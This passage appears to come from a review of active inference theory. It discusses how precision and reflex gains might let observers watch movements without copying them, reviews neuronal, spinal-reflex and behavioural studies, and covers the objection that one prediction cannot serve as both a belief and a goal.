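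Shipp and colleagues propose a circuit that could do this more selectively. The circuit centers on mirror neurons, cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees the same action. These cells are found in F5, an area of premotor cortex, and in the parietal areas that supply F5 with visual information about movement.

The circuit has three types of cell. Expectation cells represent what is happening, error cells represent mismatches, and precision cells set how strongly the error cells respond. When a monkey watches a reach, visual errors travel from the parietal areas to F5 until the expectation cells there represent a reach. These cells then send predictions to the primary motor cortex and the spinal cord, just as they would if the monkey were reaching. The monkey doesn't move because the precision cells that also project to the spinal cord become less active. The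 motor neurons still receive the prediction, but the mismatch between prediction and muscle signal has too little gain to make the muscle contract.

A separate group of precision cells in F5 becomes more active while the monkey watches and strengthens the visual errors in the parietal areas. When the monkey acts, the motor group becomes active again and the reflexes can fulfil the predictions.

The two groups have to be separate for the circuit to work. Descending axons in the cortex often branch to several areas, but if one precision cell reached both the parietal areas and the spinal cord, paying close attention to someone's movement would also strengthen the reflexes that copy it. Shipp and colleagues therefore predict that different cells in F5 project to the motor cortex and to the parietal areas. They based the circuit partly on recordings of neurons that project to the spinal cord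 and become less active during observation of a movement. They predict that similar neurons will be found in area 3a, part of the somatosensory cortex.

How the precision signal reaches the muscles is less certain. One candidate is a group of small neurons in the motor cortex and area 3a that probably connect to gamma motor neurons. Muscle spindles send signals to both the reflex and the brain, so making them less sensitive would weaken both signals, which might suit someone observing a movement but not someone performing one.

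Shipp and colleagues also leave open how much of the control comes from direct connections and how much from chemicals such as acetylcholine, which act less specifically. A chemical that acted on many pathways at once could hardly stop one hand from copying a movement while leaving the other free to stir tea.

Shipp and colleagues' proposal explains how a brain that works by active inference could watch a movement without copying it, but finding such a circuit would not show that the descending signals are predictions. If the motor cortex sends commands instead, the same wiring could carry a command along with a signal that stops it from taking effect.

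### One gain or two

Attenuation has two roles that seem to conflict. Brown and colleagues argue that the brain must lower sensory precision in order to move. Clark argues that the weight on proprioceptive errors must be high when people move and low when they watch someone else move. Shipp and colleagues compare both the shielding of the motor cortex during action and the weakening of reflexes during observation to sensory attenuation. If a single precision were involved, lowering it would have to both permit and prevent movement.

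The basic equations use a single precision, $\pi_s$, for both belief and action. *A Duet for one* (Friston and Frith, 2015) separates the two effects. In this account, the brain has to raise the reflex gain and lower the ascending gain to move.

A small example, with numbers invented for illustration, shows what the separation achieves. Let $s$ be the posture of an arm, from 0 (hanging) to 1 (raised), and let $\mu$ be the brain's belief about that posture. The brain expects the arm to be raised, and $P$ is the precision of this expectation. The ascending gain is $S$ and the reflex gain is $G$. The arm's weight pulls it back towards 0 with strength $k$. Then

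$$\dot s = -ks + G(\mu - s), \qquad \mu = \frac{P + Ss}{P + S}.$$

The arm stops moving when the reflex balances its weight. Setting $\dot s$ to zero and substituting for $\mu$ gives the final posture:

$$s^{*} = \frac{GP}{k(P+S) + GP}.$$

The table uses $k = 1$ and $P = 4$. For the observer, the expectation comes from seeing someone else raise an arm.

| Situation | $S$ | $G$ | Final posture | Final belief |
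|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, with the senses discounted | 1 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Moving, with the senses trusted | 16 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Watching, with the reflex off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Watching, with the reflex almost off | 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

Discounting the senses lets the arm rise much further. In the earlier example of a weightless arm, a lasting expectation eventually raised the arm even when the senses were precise. Here the weight constantly pulls the arm down, and precise senses keep the belief, and therefore the reflex, too low to overcome it, so the arm permanently falls short.

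The two watching cases have the same low ascending gain as the first moving case, but their low reflex gain keeps the arm down. With the reflex fully off, the brain can represent a raised arm without raising one. If a little gain remains, the arm rises slightly, like the arms of Lotze's spectators at the fencing match. This would explain why observers usually keep still but sometimes move a little. However, the explanation is very flexible, because some value of $G$ will fit almost any amount of unintended movement. To test it, researchers would need to measure the reflex gain separately.

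Setting $S$ and $G$ equal reduces the model to a single gain. The final posture is then 0.76 with both at 16, 0.44 with both at 1, and 0.09 with both at 0.1. A single gain is therefore enough to switch between acting and watching, as it was in the handwriting simulation, but in this model lowering it always weakens the movement. A second gain is necessary only to support the theory's further claim that attenuation helps people move.

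The example also doesn't show that moving requires attenuation, because raising the reflex gain from 4 to 16 brings the posture back to 0.76 even when the senses are trusted ($S = 16$). A brain could make up for precise senses with stronger reflexes, as Brown and colleagues' agent did with a firmer intention.

Two further problems appear when the observer's reflex is off. The first is that it is unclear what the belief of 0.8 is about. If it is about the observer's own arm, it is badly wrong, yet people who watch someone raise an arm don't usually think their own has gone up. If it is about the other person's arm, or about arms in general, the brain needs another belief to keep track of the observer's own arm. The ascending signals should correct this second belief, and there is no reason to discount them.

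The other problem is that reflexes also hold the body up. Suppose the observer's arm is already raised, perhaps holding a cup. If the brain prevented imitation by switching off the reflex ($G = 0$), only gravity would act on the arm, and it would fall. The brain therefore has to keep the reflex working on predictions about the observer's own posture while stopping it from acting on predictions that come from watching someone else. A gain on the whole reflex can't separate the two, so something has to mark whose body each prediction is about.

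### Knowing who is moving

To set the gains correctly, the brain has to know who is acting. Clark assumes the brain receives "cues that inform me that I am watching another agent", but doesn't say what they are or how they change the precision. Shipp and colleagues list the origin of precision among the questions their account leaves open.

The theory could easily become circular here. Clark suggests that people feel they are the agents of an action when their own predictions explain highly weighted proprioceptive errors. Friston and Frith likewise say that the precisions determine who counts as the agent. But if the brain uses the precisions to tell who is acting, it has to set them before it knows who is acting.

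This circularity may be avoidable, because an observer has evidence about who is moving that doesn't depend on the reflex gain, such as the angle from which the arm appears and whether the movement follows the observer's own plans. A generative model could infer the agent along with the other hidden causes. *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction* (Kahl and Kopp, 2018) takes roughly this approach. Its model uses mechanisms proposed for the sense of agency, the feeling of having produced an action oneself. In simulations, the model correctly recognised its own actions.

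The simulated robot in *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* learned from experience to set precisions. In each five-second cycle, it made a random movement and returned to a fixed posture while a red object moved either with its hand or independently. The robot sensed its three joint angles and the object's position. The neural network controlling the robot had one area for each sense, an association area that combined them, and an executive area at the top.

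The network trained on 24 sequences of each kind. The arm movements were the same in both sets, so they did not indicate whether the robot was moving the object. In the test, the object followed the hand for the first 100 time steps and then began to move by itself. The resulting prediction errors travelled up to the executive area and changed its state, which changed how firm the expectations in the two sensory areas were. While the robot was moving the object, the expectations were firm and the sensory areas responded little to errors. Once the object moved by itself, the expectations loosened and the responses grew. The difference was statistically reliable across ten networks trained from different starting points, and it shrank when the modellers removed units from the association or executive area.

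These results make the circularity look less worrying, because the network learned to recognise the context and set the precisions during the same training. It did this by strengthening expectations in the sensory areas, whereas Brown and colleagues' agent lowers the precision of incoming signals. Both changes reduce the weight of errors relative to expectations.

However, the robot learned to tell whether it was moving an object, not whether it was acting or watching. It moved its arm in both contexts, and a conventional controller always drove the joints towards the predicted angles. Its equivalent of the reflex gain never changed, so it could not learn to hold a movement back. The network could also detect the change of context only after prediction errors had occurred. An observer who worked this way might start to copy a movement before recognising that someone else was making it.

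The brain could avoid that delay by keeping the reflex gain for new movements low and raising it only for movements it intends to make. It wouldn't then have to recognise other people's movements in time to block them. But in active inference, an intention is itself an expectation of moving, so something would still have to select which expectations to carry out. Raising the gain would turn a selected expectation into an action, and this step looks rather like the separate act of will for which James saw no general need.

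### Birds that take turns

In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith avoid the question of timing by setting the timing in advance. They simulate a songbird that uses the same model to hear and sing songs. A slowly changing part of the model guides the course of the song, and a faster part controls the pitch and volume of each chirp.

The bird followed a song without joining in when the log precision of its auditory errors was 2 and that of the proprioceptive errors that drive its voice was −8. Raising the proprioceptive value to 8, which multiplies the precision by almost nine million, made the bird produce a sound, but it was quiet and high-pitched and had lost the structure of the song. The bird sang normally when the auditory value was also lowered from 2 to 0, which divides that precision by about seven.

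This seems to support attenuation during action, but for a different reason than in Brown and colleagues' simulation. The bird hears itself slightly later than its model predicts, and the resulting errors disrupt the beliefs that guide the song, whereas in the earlier simulation the senses correctly signalled that nothing was moving. Friston and Frith acknowledge that the model could include the delay instead, as the model for eye movements did, but they consider attenuation simpler. The birdsong simulation therefore shows that attenuation can solve the problem, but not that a singer needs it.

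It doesn't test the separation of the two proprioceptive gains either. Friston and Frith lowered the precision of hearing, and they left out the proprioceptive errors that would travel up to the brain. The bird therefore never received evidence that its vocal muscles were still. Friston and Frith note that without these errors, the descending predictions amount to motor commands and control of the muscles is effectively open-loop, or without feedback.

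When the sound of their own voice is altered, speakers start correcting it within a few hundred milliseconds. Friston and Frith's conclusion that one can talk or listen but not do both at the same time is therefore too strong for people. They soften it themselves by saying that attenuation is a matter of degree and that speakers can still notice their mistakes.

In the next simulation, two birds took turns, each singing for two seconds while the other listened. The companion paper *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* (Friston and Frith, 2015) gives the listening bird log precisions of −8 for proprioception and 2 for hearing, and the singing bird 0 and −2. When the birds were too far apart to hear each other, their songs soon diverged, because the model is chaotic and they had started from different states. When they could hear each other, their internal states synchronised almost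 at once, and each bird continued the song from where the other had left off, with each new phrase differing from the one before.

The companion paper also includes a simulation in which the birds learn. One started with a weaker link between the slow and fast parts of its model, which made its song simpler. Over 32 one-second exchanges, the two birds' models converged and both sang fairly rich songs. When they couldn't hear each other, both had stopped singing by about the 16th exchange. They learned mostly while listening, when hearing was precise, and they heard only silence then. The gain settings therefore affect what an agent learns as well as what it does. Friston and Frith say that the learning problem was difficult and that they needed several attempts to find a version the birds could learn efficiently.

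In the duet, each bird's expectations describe the song regardless of which bird is singing, so the expectations are "neither yours nor mine". Only the precisions determine whether a bird sings the next phrase or hears it.

That makes controlling the precisions even more important, and in the duet the modellers set them by a timetable. Friston and Frith say that a full account would need beliefs about when to listen and when to talk, which they haven't modelled. The timetable also means that neither bird ever has to follow one song while singing another, which would be the hardest situation.

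### When watching gets in the way

Proietti, Pezzulo and Tessari (2023) come closer to that situation in *An active inference model of hierarchical action understanding, learning and imitation*. They simulated a learner who watches a tennis teacher. The learner can look at only one part of the scene at a time, such as the teacher's head or racket. From these glimpses, it infers the teacher's current posture, then which of six shots the teacher is playing, and finally whether the shot is a forehand, a backhand or a smash. Each shot is a fixed sequence of four postures. To imitate the teacher, the learner performs the sequence it has inferred to be most probable.

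In the last simulation by Proietti and colleagues, one learner saw a smash and then played the same shot, while another saw one shot and had to play a different one. (The paper's text and figure caption differ on which shot the second learner saw.) The second learner was less certain which posture should come next, because the sequence it had just seen still seemed partly plausible. Proietti and colleagues conclude that shared representations make imitation easier and other actions harder, as experiments with people also suggest.

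The simulation gives a good reason to expect interference if people use the same representations to watch and to act. It doesn't explain how observers keep still, because the modellers set when the learner responded and whether it imitated. The model also leaves out the muscles, so it has no reflex gain to lower, and a shot that the learner has only seen can't trigger an unintended movement.

Using the same states for watching and acting is even harder when someone has to do both at once. A boxer, for example, has to follow an opponent's left jab while throwing a different punch with their own left arm. A single set of states, like the one in the handwriting simulation, can represent only one path for a left arm at a time. If the states represent the opponent's jab, they can't also guide the boxer's own punch, however the gains are set.

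The brain could avoid this problem by running two copies of the model, one for each boxer. The copies could share the same assumptions about how arms move but encode different beliefs about what each arm is doing. Only the boxer's own copy would need a connection to the muscles. The copy for the opponent could predict how the jab feels without causing the boxer to perform it, so the brain wouldn't have to weaken the reflexes to prevent imitation.

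## What observers' neurons, muscles and voices show

When a monkey watches someone pick up a piece of fruit, its hand stays still. In the circuit that Shipp and colleagues propose, the prediction of a grasp travels down to the monkey's spinal cord, but the hand doesn't move because the reflex gain is low. The brain might also stop the signal before it reaches the spinal cord, using the same inhibition that keeps a hand still at any other time.

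### Neurons that fall silent

Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009), in *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, recorded neurons that project from premotor area F5 towards the spinal cord. Their two macaques sometimes took food themselves and sometimes watched an experimenter take it between finger and thumb. Vigneswaran, Philipp and colleagues (2013), in *M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression*, did much the same in the primary motor cortex, also with two macaques, one of which seems to have taken part in the earlier study.

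| | F5 | Primary motor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 64 | 132 |
| Fired more while the monkey watched | 14 (22%) | 45 (34%) |
| Fired less while the monkey watched | 17 (27%) | 32 (24%) |
| Fired less while watching but more while grasping | 14 (22%) | 27 (20%) |

Some of the neurons in the last row stopped firing while the monkey watched. *Corticospinal mirror neurons* (Kraskov, Philipp and colleagues, 2014) later reported mirror properties in three macaques, in 52% of these output neurons in F5 and 58% of those in the primary motor cortex.

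Shipp and colleagues interpret the neurons that fall silent as precision cells, whose drop in activity weakens the reflexes. Vigneswaran and colleagues suggest, more simply, that the motor neurons receive too little excitation to fire. Even the neurons that became more active during watching fired less than during grasping. In one monkey, their activity rose by 17% of the maximum change while it watched and by 64% while it grasped. In the other, the figures were 44% and 60%.

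The explanations differ in what the silent neurons normally do. A precision cell changes how strongly motor neurons respond to a mismatch, whereas an ordinary excitatory cell adds to their input. Recording when a neuron fires can't show which role it has. Vigneswaran and colleagues tested 34 mirror neurons for a direct effect on hand muscles and found it in five. Three of these fired more while the monkey watched, and two fired less.

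Those three neurons limit where a gate could be. The spinal cord can turn down sensory input by inhibiting the endings of the incoming fibres, but Vigneswaran and colleagues note that this inhibition doesn't act on direct connections from the cortex. A gate that only weakened sensory input therefore wouldn't stop these neurons from exciting the muscles.

Kraskov and colleagues doubt that the silent neurons exist to prevent imitation. Adult macaques rarely imitate, and some of the neurons also fell silent when the experimenter mimed the grip without food or reached into a bowl that hid the grasp. The researchers suggest that the neurons may help to withhold many kinds of hand movement. That role fits ordinary inhibition of movement at least as well as it fits a gate for other people's actions.

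### Watching and holding still

If ordinary inhibition keeps an observer still, activity in the motor cortex should be similar when a monkey watches a grasp and when it is told not to move. Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov (2020), in *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, compared these situations in two macaques. On each trial, a light signalled the monkey to grasp an object, watch the experimenter grasp it, or stay still. The researchers recorded 302 neurons and examined the pattern of activity across each group of neurons.

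In F5, the pattern during watching overlapped with the pattern during grasping more than chance would predict. This wasn't true in the primary motor cortex, where early activity during watching was more like activity when the monkey had to stay still. For the neurons there that project to the spinal cord, the overlap with staying still was 0.32 for one grip and 0.39 for the other, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for grasping.

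This is the strongest evidence here for ordinary inhibition, because the monkey had no one else's movement to predict on the trials when it had to stay still. It also suggests that much of the signal for the observed grasp is lost between F5 and the primary motor cortex, whereas Shipp and colleagues expect the prediction to continue to the spinal cord.

The result doesn't rule out their circuit. If some neurons in the primary motor cortex signal precision, the overall pattern of activity should change between grasping and watching even if the prediction stays the same. The similarity between watching and staying still could be partly because the monkeys had learned to keep their hands down in both conditions. By about 300 ms after the light, activity in the primary motor cortex differed reliably between the two.

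Muscle activity can also distort such comparisons. Jerjian and colleagues found that in watching trials with slightly more muscle activity, the output neurons' pattern for one grip was a little closer to their pattern during grasping. A monkey that tenses its hand while watching could therefore appear to have stronger mirror activity than it really has.

### Reflexes in people who watch

Researchers can test the spinal cord more directly with the H-reflex. An electric pulse to a nerve excites the fibres that normally carry signals from the muscle spindles, and the size of the muscle's response shows how easily those signals make the motor neurons fire. If observers weaken their reflexes, this response should shrink.

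Baldissera, Cavallari and colleagues measured a spinal reflex in a muscle that bends the fingers while people watched hand actions on a television (*Modulation of spinal excitability during observation of hand actions in humans*, 2001). The reflex grew as the hand on the screen opened, shrank as it closed, and recovered as it lifted the object. They reported that this pattern was the opposite of the muscle's activity in a real grasp, and suggested that the spinal cord works as an "inverted mirror" to prevent observers from copying the action.

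But Montagna, Cerri and colleagues (2005), in *Excitability changes in human corticospinal projections to muscles moving hand and fingers*, found that the reflex may not be inverted. In five people, the same muscle's reflex again peaked as the observed hand opened, and so did its response to magnetic pulses over the motor cortex. The muscle's activity followed the same time course when the participants made the grasp themselves, so the reflex matched their own way of grasping. *The role of attention in human motor resonance* explains such findings by proposing that the cortical signal reaches the spinal motor neurons but stays too weak to cause movement.

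Later studies suggest that much of the inhibition that keeps observers from copying a movement happens in the cortex. Arias, Robles-García and colleagues (2014), in *Balancing the excitability of M1 circuitry during movement observation without overt replication*, tested 66 people in a series of experiments. About 500 ms after an observed movement began, the pathway from the cortex to the muscle became less excitable, but spinal excitability, which had risen while people were expecting to see a movement, stayed high. *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans* reports a similar drop between 200 and 300 ms, specific to the muscles involved in the observed action. The brain seems to start preparing the observed movement and then suppress it.

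A raised spinal response fits poorly with a low reflex gain but doesn't rule it out. A descending prediction could make the motor neurons easier to excite while a lower gain weakened their response to the spindles, and the H-reflex measures only the combined result.

After a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, an active muscle briefly goes quiet, and a longer silence suggests more inhibition. *Cortical inhibition and self attribution during action observation* used the rubber hand illusion to change whose hand people thought they were watching. The silence was longer than for a still hand when people took the moving hand to be their own, and shorter when they attributed it to someone else. If this kind of inhibition prevented imitation, the silence should have been longer for the other person's hand.

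Imagining a movement also changes the spinal cord. *Spinal plasticity with motor imagery practice* found that the circuits acting on the endings of incoming fibres changed while people imagined using their calf muscles, and changed more after 20 minutes of practice. These circuits could adjust the gain of a reflex. According to the abstract, a small signal from the cortex may cause the changes, but that signal could equally be a weak motor command.

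### Watching while walking

Sitting still is an easy test because observers don't need their reflexes and can turn them down. Behrendt, de Lussanet and Wagner (2014), in *Observing a Movement Correction during Walking Affects Evoked Responses*, tested eight people who needed their reflexes because they were walking on a treadmill. The participants walked in step with a walking figure made of moving dots. The figure sometimes stepped over an obstacle, and just before it did, the participants received an electric pulse at the ankle.

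The observers' reflexes changed as if they were about to step over the obstacle themselves. The response increased in the shin muscle, which lifts the foot, and decreased in a calf muscle, which pushes it down. But when there was no pulse, Behrendt and colleagues found no significant change in the observers' steps, although the figure raised its foot 60% higher than usual.

This is evidence against a gate that turns off all of an observer's reflexes. The gate might still affect some of them, since the pulse tested a reflex to skin stimulation rather than the stretch reflex that is supposed to carry out proprioceptive predictions. Behrendt and colleagues suggest that watching prepares people to react quickly without changing what they are doing. A learned association between seeing an obstacle and getting ready for it would have the same effect.

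The claim that walking didn't change is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports a *p* value of 0.12 for step height, but its *t* value of 2.4 for eight people corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.05.

### When movements leak through

Watching a movement can affect what people are doing. Kilner, Paulignan and Blakemore (2003), in *An interference effect of observed biological movement on action*, asked people to move an arm while watching a person or a robot make either the same movement or a different one. Participants' movements became more variable when they watched a person make a different movement, but there was no evidence of this effect when they watched the robot.

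The precision account can explain this result. People need a high reflex gain to move their own arm, and while the gain is high, a prediction about someone else's arm could affect their own. Learned associations explain the result just as easily, because people have spent years moving in time with other people and very little time moving with robots. The experiment measured movements, not reflexes, so it can't show whether predictions about the other arm reached the observer's reflexes.

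The rubber hand illusion is a better test of whether predictions can move muscles. *Recalibration of hand position sense during unconscious active and passive movement* reports that people usually misjudge the position of their hidden hand by 10–15% of the distance to the rubber one. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* (Limanowski, 2022) describes experiments in which the hidden hand also moved or pushed towards the rubber hand without the person noticing. Lanillos and colleagues measured such forces in virtual reality and reproduced them with an active inference model. In the model, the brain comes to predict that the hand is nearer the fake one, and the muscles act to make the prediction true.

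The direction of the push seems to be the best evidence in this group that predictions drive muscles. Suppose someone is trying to keep their hand still, and the illusion makes it seem to have shifted left towards the rubber hand. A standard controller would correct the apparent error by pushing right. Active inference predicts a push to the left, which is what happens.

The experiment isn't conclusive, because a standard controller could have a different goal, such as aligning the felt hand with the seen one. People normally feel their hand where they see it, so they could have learned to correct any mismatch automatically. The experiment also doesn't test how people avoid copying others, because participants take the rubber hand to be their own.

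The size of the push could help test the active inference account. Limanowski points out that if the misjudged hand position causes the push, people who misjudge it more should push harder. If pushing is instead an alternative to changing the belief, they should push less. An earlier study by Asai found a weak positive correlation between misjudgement and force, which favours the first possibility. Limanowski also speculates that the brain gives proprioception less weight during the illusion, which would make an involuntary movement easier to start.

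### What people carry over to their own actions

Watching can also affect a later action. Ikegami and Ganesh (2017), in *Shared Mechanisms in the Estimation of Self-Generated Actions*, had 16 expert darts players watch videos of a novice's throws. The videos didn't show where the darts landed. The experts guessed the result of each throw and were then told the answer. Between rounds of watching, they threw their own darts with the lights off and marked where they thought each one had landed.

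As the experts got better at predicting the novice's throws, their own darts landed further from the centre, but their estimates of where those darts had landed didn't shift to match. Neither effect appeared after they learned to predict a novice bowler. In a second experiment, Ikegami and Ganesh misled experts about where the novice was aiming and didn't tell them where the darts landed. The experts' predictions didn't improve, and their own throws didn't get worse.

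These controls make it unlikely that merely watching bad throws caused the decline. They support the idea that people use some of the same knowledge to predict their own actions and those of others. Remembering which throws led to which outcomes would explain the better predictions, but it's harder to see why it would make the experts' own throws worse. However, Ikegami and Ganesh explain the results with a forward model, so the results don't favour active inference over standard motor control. The results aren't evidence for or against a gate either, because the interference appeared when the experts threw, not while they watched.

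Similarly, a speaker's pronunciation can drift towards a voice they have just heard, which researchers call phonetic convergence. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that active inference could model this. But when speakers hear an altered version of their own voice, their speech moves away from what they heard. The theory therefore has to explain why speakers shift towards a sound when it comes from someone else but away from the same kind of sound when it seems to be their own.

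Another person's voice may change what the speaker expects a word to sound like, while an unexpected sound in their own voice changes what they expect a given mouth position to produce. If so, the brain would have to know whose voice it was hearing to update the right expectation. A speaker who remembered recent examples of a word and drew on them when speaking would also converge, without any proprioceptive predictions or change in precision. As with the darts players, the drift appears when people act, so it isn't evidence that a gate failed while they listened.

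### Watching someone walk with vibrating legs

In *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation*, Hilt, Gueugneau and colleagues (2026) tested whether observers use signals from their own bodies to predict someone else's movement. They vibrated people's hamstrings or shin muscles at 85 Hz, which creates false sensations of movement. Nine people imagined walking 9 m forwards or backwards, 12 times in each condition, and later walked the same distance.

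Another nine people each watched someone walk the 9 m at the observer's usual speed. Goggles blocked their view after 3 m, and they pressed a stopwatch when they thought the walker had reached the end. The table shows how hamstring vibration affected the times.

| Task | Forward walking | Backward walking |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining walking | 8.3% shorter | 7.6% longer |
| Actually walking | 8.7% shorter | 7.7% longer |
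| Timing someone else's walk | 10.3% longer | 9.2% shorter |

Vibrating the shin muscles made people feel they were tilting backwards but didn't change any of the times. In smaller control groups, vibrating the hamstrings at 40 Hz, which produces no illusion, didn't change them either. Distraction therefore probably doesn't explain the effects, especially as they reversed with the direction of walking.

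Hilt and colleagues argue that the vibration made observers expect a faster forward walk. The walker then looked slow by comparison, so observers thought the walk would take longer. During imagery, observers had no real walker to compare with the expectation, so the imagined walk was faster.

The basic equation for belief in active inference wouldn't produce this comparison. A forward walk took about 7.5 seconds. If vibration shortened the expected time by 8%, to 6.9 seconds, then any weighted average of expectation and sight would lie between 6.9 and 7.5 seconds, whatever their precisions. The observers' estimates were about 8.3 seconds. A model might still produce the result if observers judged someone else's walking speed against their sense of their own, but that would be an additional mechanism.

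Hilt and colleagues also simulated the estimates, but they set the initial error to 10% to match the data, so the simulation can't explain why observers erred in that direction. It shows only how more visual evidence could correct the error. In an experiment with six new observers, the error disappeared when they could see the walker for 6 m instead of 3 m.

Vibrating observers' legs changed what they saw, so observers evidently keep using signals from their own muscles, at least in this task. If they gave almost no weight to proprioception, as the agent in the handwriting simulation did, the vibration should have had little effect. The result is compatible with the proposed gate if the gate lowers only the reflex gain, but the experiment didn't measure reflexes.

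The groups were small, and the evidence for one link between imagining and walking is weaker than the paper suggests. Under vibration, the time people took to imagine the walk correlated closely with the time they took to complete it. Hilt and colleagues interpret this as a link between the size of the vibration's effect on imagining and the size of its effect on walking. But people who usually walk slowly probably imagine walking slowly too, so the times could correlate even if the two effects were unrelated.

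### Separating a gain from ordinary inhibition

To test for a gate, researchers would need to measure the stretch reflex with stretches of several sizes. Suppose that stretching a muscle by 1, 2 or 3 mm normally produces responses of 10, 20 and 30 units. If inhibition subtracts 5 units, the responses become 5, 15 and 25. If the brain halves the reflex gain, they become 5, 10 and 15. The smallest stretch produces the same response in both cases, so only the larger stretches can distinguish subtraction from reduced gain.

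Researchers could make these measurements while people watch a movement, imagine it, or hold still without seeing one. Because some kinds of inhibition also reduce responses in proportion, a lower gain alone wouldn't confirm the theory. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could make the same moving virtual hand appear to belong to the participant on some trials and to someone else on others. A precision gate should lower the gain more when the hand seems to be someone else's and the participant strongly expects it to move. If ordinary inhibition is enough to explain the lower gain, the gain should depend on the need to stay still, regardless of whose hand it seems to be.

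In monkeys, researchers could apply the same stretches while recording the neurons that stop firing. If these are precision cells, the stretch reflex should grow less steeply as the stretch increases on trials when these neurons fire less, even after accounting for the overall excitability of the motor neurons.

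## Whether one prediction can be both a belief and a goal

Finding a gate of this kind would show how the brain keeps some predictions from moving the body. It wouldn't explain why a person wants one outcome more than another, because the basic version of active inference has no separate component for desire.

People often attempt things they expect to fail at, which is difficult to reconcile with active inference. Suppose a patient who has spent three weeks in bed wants to stand up. Her legs are weak and she gives herself only a one in five chance, but she tries anyway. According to the theory, she gets up by predicting that she is standing, yet she also expects to fail.

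### Goals as stubborn predictions

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what ought to change when they don't match the world. If the patient wrongly believes that she is standing, she should give up the belief, but if she wants to be standing and isn't, she has a reason to get up. Theories of economic choice similarly separate the two, using probabilities to represent how likely outcomes are and utilities to represent how good they would be.

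In basic active inference, a person has only the prediction "I am standing". It works like a belief if signals from her legs can correct it, and like a goal if it is too firm for them to correct. Clark's *Beyond desire?* defends a view of this kind, in which desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape a person's predictions.

The same idea is supposed to explain motivation in general. Critics ask why an animal that reduces prediction errors doesn't settle in a dark room, where nothing would surprise it. The usual answer is that the animal firmly expects to have a full stomach. As it gets hungry, this expectation produces errors that the animal can remove only by going out to eat. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this version of the theory "optimistic", because the agent expects what is good for it, unlike the patient on the bed.

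### Wanting one thing and expecting another

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that one prediction can't be both a belief and a goal. Their example is a person whose hand is hanging by their side but who wants it to be holding a mug. A single state can't represent both where the hand is and where it should be. They say adjusting precision doesn't help because precision is "zero-sum", so putting more weight on the prediction means putting less on the evidence that could correct it.

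Let 0 mean sitting and 1 mean standing. If the patient's brain gives the prediction and the sensory evidence equal weight, its estimate is 0.5, a half crouch. That is wrong both as a belief about where she is and as a goal. More precise evidence would make the estimate a better belief but a worse goal, and a firmer prediction would do the reverse. The brain could be very confident in both the prediction and the evidence, but their weights in the average must add up to one, so the estimate would still be a compromise. The objection therefore seems sound for a brain with a single estimate of posture, but it would not apply to a brain with one estimate of where the body is and another of where it should be.

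People also seem to track their bodies while they act. Yon and colleagues point out that someone reaching for an object can correct the hand's path when something unexpectedly disturbs it. Such corrections are weaker evidence against the theory, because attenuation need not be complete, and the brain could discount signals from the muscles while still tracking the hand by sight. But the patient needs to notice if a knee starts to buckle, so it would be risky to discount signals from the legs.

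The patient's belief that she has only a 20% chance of standing is a harder problem. In this theory, she gets off the bed only if she firmly predicts that she is standing, and a firm prediction is a confident one. Sensory evidence that she is still on the bed would outweigh a prediction as weak as 20%, so she wouldn't move, but if she were confident enough to move, she wouldn't expect to fail.

Yon and colleagues give two similar clinical examples. People with a drug addiction can feel compelled to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

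The philosopher Colin Klein, whose argument Junker and colleagues develop, raises a related problem about learning. If a doctor tells the patient that standing today would tear her stitches, she should stop trying to stand. Hours of sitting shouldn't make her give up, even though they are also evidence that she won't be standing soon. Her prediction therefore has to change in response to the warning but not in response to the sitting. It could include exceptions ("I will stand, unless it would tear my stitches, or unless ..."), but they would have to cover almost every situation she might meet.

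Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they object to a theory in which no level distinguishes them.

### A planner with preferences

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reply in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* that models of motor control don't need desires, but models of decision-making do have them, although no term in the mathematics is called a desire. The patient could then want one outcome and expect another while she plans, while a lower level that uses only predictions controls the movement.

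One simple way to plan would be to assume the goal has been reached and infer which action led to it. According to *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020), this method accounts for how desirable a goal is but not for whether the agent can reach it. It would also encourage wishful thinking. If the patient assumed she had stood up, she would have to infer that her legs were strong.

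Planning models use expected free energy instead. Ordinary free energy depends on a signal that has already arrived, whereas expected free energy scores a plan by what would probably happen if the agent followed it. For a plan $u$,

$$G(u)=\underbrace{\sum_o q(o\mid u)\,\ln\frac{q(o\mid u)}{c(o)}}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\sum_s q(s\mid u)\,H(s)}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Here $q(o\mid u)$ is the probability the agent gives to the outcome $o$ under the plan, and $c(o)$ is the probability of that outcome in a separate distribution representing the agent's preferences. Risk measures how far the expected outcomes are from the preferred ones. In the second term, $q(s\mid u)$ is the probability of ending up in the hidden state $s$, and $H(s)$ is the agent's uncertainty about what it would observe there. For instance, ambiguity would be high if the patient tried to stand in the dark with numb feet.

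Plans with lower expected free energy are more probable. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, gives the rule that the logarithm of a plan's probability is proportional to minus its expected free energy, or

$$p(u)\propto e^{-\gamma G(u)}.$$

Junker and colleagues leave out the minus sign when they state the formula in words. The parameter $\gamma$ is a precision that sets how strongly the agent favours the better plan. Krupnik reports that Smith and colleagues use a precision to represent how strong a desire is.

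The patient can try to stand, with a 20% chance of success, or stay seated. She can easily tell whether she is standing, so the ambiguity is zero. The table uses invented numbers and $\gamma = 1$ to show what she would do with different preferences.

| Preferred probability of standing | Risk if she tries | Risk if she stays | Probability that she tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 52% |
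| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 62% |
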